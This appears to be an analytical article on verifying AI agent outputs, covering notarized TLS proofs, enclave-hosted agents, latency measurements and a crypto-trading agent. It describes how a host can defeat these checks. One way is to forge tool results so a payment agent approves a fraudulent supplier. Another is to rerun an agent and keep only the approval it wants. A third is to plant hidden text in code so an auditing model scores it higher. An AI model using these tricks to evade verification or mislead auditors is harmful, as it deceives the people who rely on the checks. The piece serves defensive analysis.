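No single proof method suits every part of an agent, so VET lets each part use its own. The composition theorem gives the conditions under which the separate proofs add up to a proof for the whole agent. If the core's proof method is sound against a class of adversaries Adv(core), and each tool's method is sound against a class Adv(*t*), then the combined method is sound against:

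> Adv(agent) = Adv(core) ∩ Adv(*t*₁) ∩ Adv(*t*₂) ∩ …

If the bank accepts an output that isn't authentic, at least one step must contain a false reply or tool result whose proof passed, because the bank has already checked that the steps fit together. Someone must therefore have broken that component's proof method. If the chance of a false result passing is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for each proof, and a trace contains 32 proofs, the chance that any false result passes is at most 32 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁹⁵.

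The classes intersect because the host needs to falsify only one component. Suppose the proof for the payment agent's model relies on an outside notary, and the proof for the agent's supplier list relies on an enclave.

| What the host has | Proof for the model | Proof for the supplier list | Whole agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of its own software | Secure | Secure | Secure |
| An attestation key extracted from a chip | Secure | Broken | Broken |
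| The notary's signing key | Broken | Secure | Broken |

In the second row, the host can forge a result that lists Northgate as an approved supplier and send it to the real model, which reasonably proposes to pay Northgate. The proof of the model's reply is genuine, but it doesn't help the bank because the reply was based on a forged result.

Each additional tool therefore gives the host another possible flaw to exploit. If an agent has five components, each proved by a different method, and each method independently has a 2 per cent chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. Requiring two different proofs for the same component, like requiring proofs from two zkVMs, lowers the risk because the host would have to defeat both.

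The theorem covers one model that takes one step at a time. Grigor and colleagues leave to future work any agents that run several models in parallel.

### Notarized connections

For many agents, the host runs only the orchestration code and sends model requests to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The company could run the model in an enclave and return attestation reports, but it would have to change its servers. Cryptographic proofs are still far too slow for models of this size.

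The host can save its encrypted conversation with the provider, but the saved copy doesn't prove to the bank what the provider sent. TLS gives both ends of a connection the same secret keys for encrypting and authenticating messages. A host that has those keys can write a reply itself and claim that the provider sent it.

Notarized TLS transcripts, which Grigor and colleagues call Web Proofs, get around this by bringing in a third party:

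1. The host connects to the provider together with a notary. Each has only a share of the client's keys, so neither can complete the connection alone.
2. The host sends the request and reads the reply. The notary helps with the encryption but never sees either in readable form.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the conversation, which fixes its contents without revealing them.
4. The host shows the bank the parts it needs and hides others, such as the password for its account with the provider. The bank checks them against the notary's signature.

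The provider doesn't have to change anything or even know about the notary. But the bank has to trust that the notary won't help the host or lose its signing key, since either would allow forged conversations.

Grigor and colleagues call this a strictly weaker assumption than trusting an enclave, because independent organisations can run notaries, several notaries can share the job, or the notary can itself run in an enclave. The argument is convincing for secrecy, since the notary never sees the messages. For integrity, it depends on who runs the notary. The AID contains only the notary's public key, so the bank has to find out whose key it is. If a host ran its own notary and listed that key, the signature would be worthless.

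The bank also has to trust the model's provider. A Web Proof shows that a reply came from a certain web address in response to a request for, say, Claude Haiku 4.5. It doesn't show which weights produced the reply or whether the provider added instructions of its own. VET assumes that outside services behave as specified.

If providers signed their replies, the bank wouldn't need a notary, but it would still have to trust the provider. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed statements that link a model's reply to the request. It doesn't claim that these statements prove the exact weights or the absence of hidden prompts, and it notes that a malicious signer's signature proves only that the signer signed the statement.

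A third option, the TEE proxy, is an enclave that forwards messages to a service and signs a record of them. It is faster than a notary, but it handles the messages in readable form, so an attack on the enclave could expose passwords and instructions. Grigor and colleagues recommend it for public data such as prices.

### Overhead and a trading agent

Grigor and colleagues measured how long one message takes with each method, using a 500-byte request and a 1-kilobyte reply. The notarized column gives the times for the first and 32nd messages of a conversation, with the slowdown compared to a direct call in brackets.

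| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Notarized, first / 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s (1.5×) / 7.3 s (3.4×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s (1.4×) / 6.6 s (3.7×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s (1.2×) / 8.9 s (1.9×) |
| Ministral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s (1.8×) / 5.9 s (7.9×) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s (1.8×) / 6.0 s (6.7×) |

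The paper reports that the overhead is typically below three times a direct call. This holds for every model's first message, but by the 32nd only Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still below three. Over a whole 32-message conversation with Claude Haiku 4.5, notarization took about 2.4 times as long as direct calls would have. The slowdown grows because each request repeats the entire conversation, and a notarized connection takes longer to set up the more data it has to carry. Model size has little effect on the slowdown.

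The researchers reduced the delay by preparing the next connection while the current one was still in use. With a single long connection, their system handled only six messages. An agent could also summarise old messages to keep its requests short. The notaries in the main tests accepted at most 64 kilobytes in each direction, or roughly 10,000 words. An agent that reads contracts could easily exceed that limit.

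As a case study, the group built VeriTrade, an agent that trades cryptocurrency. It gets prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket through a TEE proxy. Claude Haiku 4.5 decides what to trade, and each of its replies comes with a Web Proof. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when a TEE proxy handled the model's replies too. Both are fast enough for an agent that trades occasionally.

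VeriTrade shows that the parts work together, but the paper reports no attempts to attack it. The proofs let anyone check afterwards that a trade came from the declared agent. A host that has the trading key could still make its own trades unless whoever holds the money refuses any trade without a valid proof, as the bank can with the payment agent.

### Keeping the best of ten runs

Grigor and colleagues claim only that VET authenticates outputs. They say it doesn't achieve a stronger goal they define, host-independent autonomy, which also requires that the host can't significantly influence the agent's decisions by hidden means. A host can delay or suppress a result. It also sees each result first, so VeriTrade's host could buy a currency just before the agent's order raised the price. And it can reuse an old proof, because a proof of this morning's price is still valid this afternoon.

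The host can exploit the model's randomness as well. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can lead to different decisions. Suppose the payment agent receives a doubtful invoice from Northgate and approves it in 20 per cent of runs. The host runs the agent ten times on the same invoice. The chance that at least one run approves it is:

> 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

| Runs | Chance of at least one approval |
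|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

The host can run the agent several times, send the bank the run it likes, and delete the others. That run has a valid trace, with the right model, instructions and tool results. At VeriTrade's speed, ten runs take about a minute, or less if the host does them in parallel.

The owner might notice a pattern across many invoices. Out of 20 similar invoices, an honest host would get about four approved, and a host that always makes ten runs would get about 18. The owner could run the same model on the same invoices to learn that about four approvals is normal. But this wouldn't reveal a host that cheated only once, on a large invoice.

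Committing to the request in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the same request can still produce ten different answers. Grigor and colleagues suggest using timestamps and public random numbers to guard against old proofs. These would show when a run took place, but not how many other runs the host discarded.

The bank could instead remove the randomness by sending a random number with each invoice, which the model would have to use for all its random choices. If the model always gave the same answer to the same request and number, rerunning it would be pointless. The provider would have to offer exactly repeatable results, which is difficult on hardware that processes many customers' requests together.

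A public log would work with ordinary models if the host couldn't leave runs out of it. *Right to History* keeps its log in a tree of hashes, so anyone who has an earlier top hash can detect a later change or deletion. But it assumes that the software writing the log and the hardware running it can be trusted, and it leaves machine-checked verification of that software to future work. A host that controls both could make nine runs on another machine and log only the tenth.

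The notary is better placed to keep the log, because the host can't produce a Web Proof without the notary. Before each run, the host would register the invoice's number with the notary, which would publish an entry. The bank would accept only the first run for each invoice, so the host's chance of getting Northgate's invoice approved would go back to 20 per cent. The notary has to make the entry before the model replies. Otherwise the host could read an unwelcome answer, break the connection and claim it had failed. The bank would also need a rule for connections that really fail, perhaps sending the invoice to the owner.

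The host can still do trial runs without the notary. These don't help it if the request is fixed, because the registered run is a new random draw. But if the host can choose the wording of the invoice, it can try a thousand versions and register the one that the model approves most often. The host controls the wording of Northgate's invoices, so neither the log nor the random number prevents this.

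### Agents in enclaves

In 2024, members of Nous Research and the Teleport and Flashbots teams tried to build an agent, TEE_HEE, whose developers couldn't speak for it. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes how the agent posted on X every 30 minutes from an Intel TDX enclave.

The developers gave the enclave the passwords of an email account and an X account. The program in the enclave checked that the email account had no recovery options, then replaced the password with one that only the program had. It did the same for the X account, linked it to that email address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. It then immediately produced an attestation report containing the account's name. Anyone could compare the report with the published code and conclude that the developers had locked themselves out.

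VET lets outsiders recognise a genuine output, whereas this design is meant to stop the developers from posting anything else under the agent's name. It works only while nobody extracts the enclave's secrets, and X itself could presumably still take over the account. The developers could also switch the machine off, and they had set the program to release the passwords after seven days so that they could recover the account.

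TEE_HEE's language model ran outside the enclave. The agent sent its requests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, and its developers said they relied on OpenRouter to run the right one. If OpenRouter had substituted another model or rewritten the instructions, the attestation report would have been the same. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running such forwarding services in enclaves too.

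Nous Research argues that only enclaves, not cryptographic methods, can give an agent exclusive control of an account. This seems too strong for accounts that use a signing key, because several independent operators can each hold part of the key, so that none ever has all of it. The operators could still collude, as the hosts in a vote could.

Enclaves remain uncommon among agent platforms. Grigor and colleagues examined seven platforms that advertise autonomous agents and found that the operator controls execution on four. The other three offered partial protection, such as optional or experimental use of enclaves. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still lists attested execution of agents' actions as a gap. It describes adapting enclaves to language models, with their random outputs and large memory needs, as a significant engineering challenge.

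A further problem is that many companies won't publish their agents' code or weights. The bank can use a measurement of secret code to check that the code hasn't changed, but not to learn what it does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a proposal in which a language model inside an enclave reads the secret code and publishes a score based on the weaknesses it finds. This is much weaker than a proof, because the model can miss things and an agent's developer could hide text in the code that leads the model to give a better score.

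*Attestable Audit* (2026) covers the case where the model's weights are secret. The software that runs the model is public, and the bank can verify its measurement. The software hashes the weights when it loads them and includes the hash in the attestation report. An auditing program in another enclave tests the same weights and certifies the results, such as a score for resisting instructions that attackers hide in documents. The bank can then detect whether the host has swapped the payment agent's model. But if the certified model resists 95 per cent of the test attacks, a host that can write invoices will look for attacks like the 5 per cent that succeeded.
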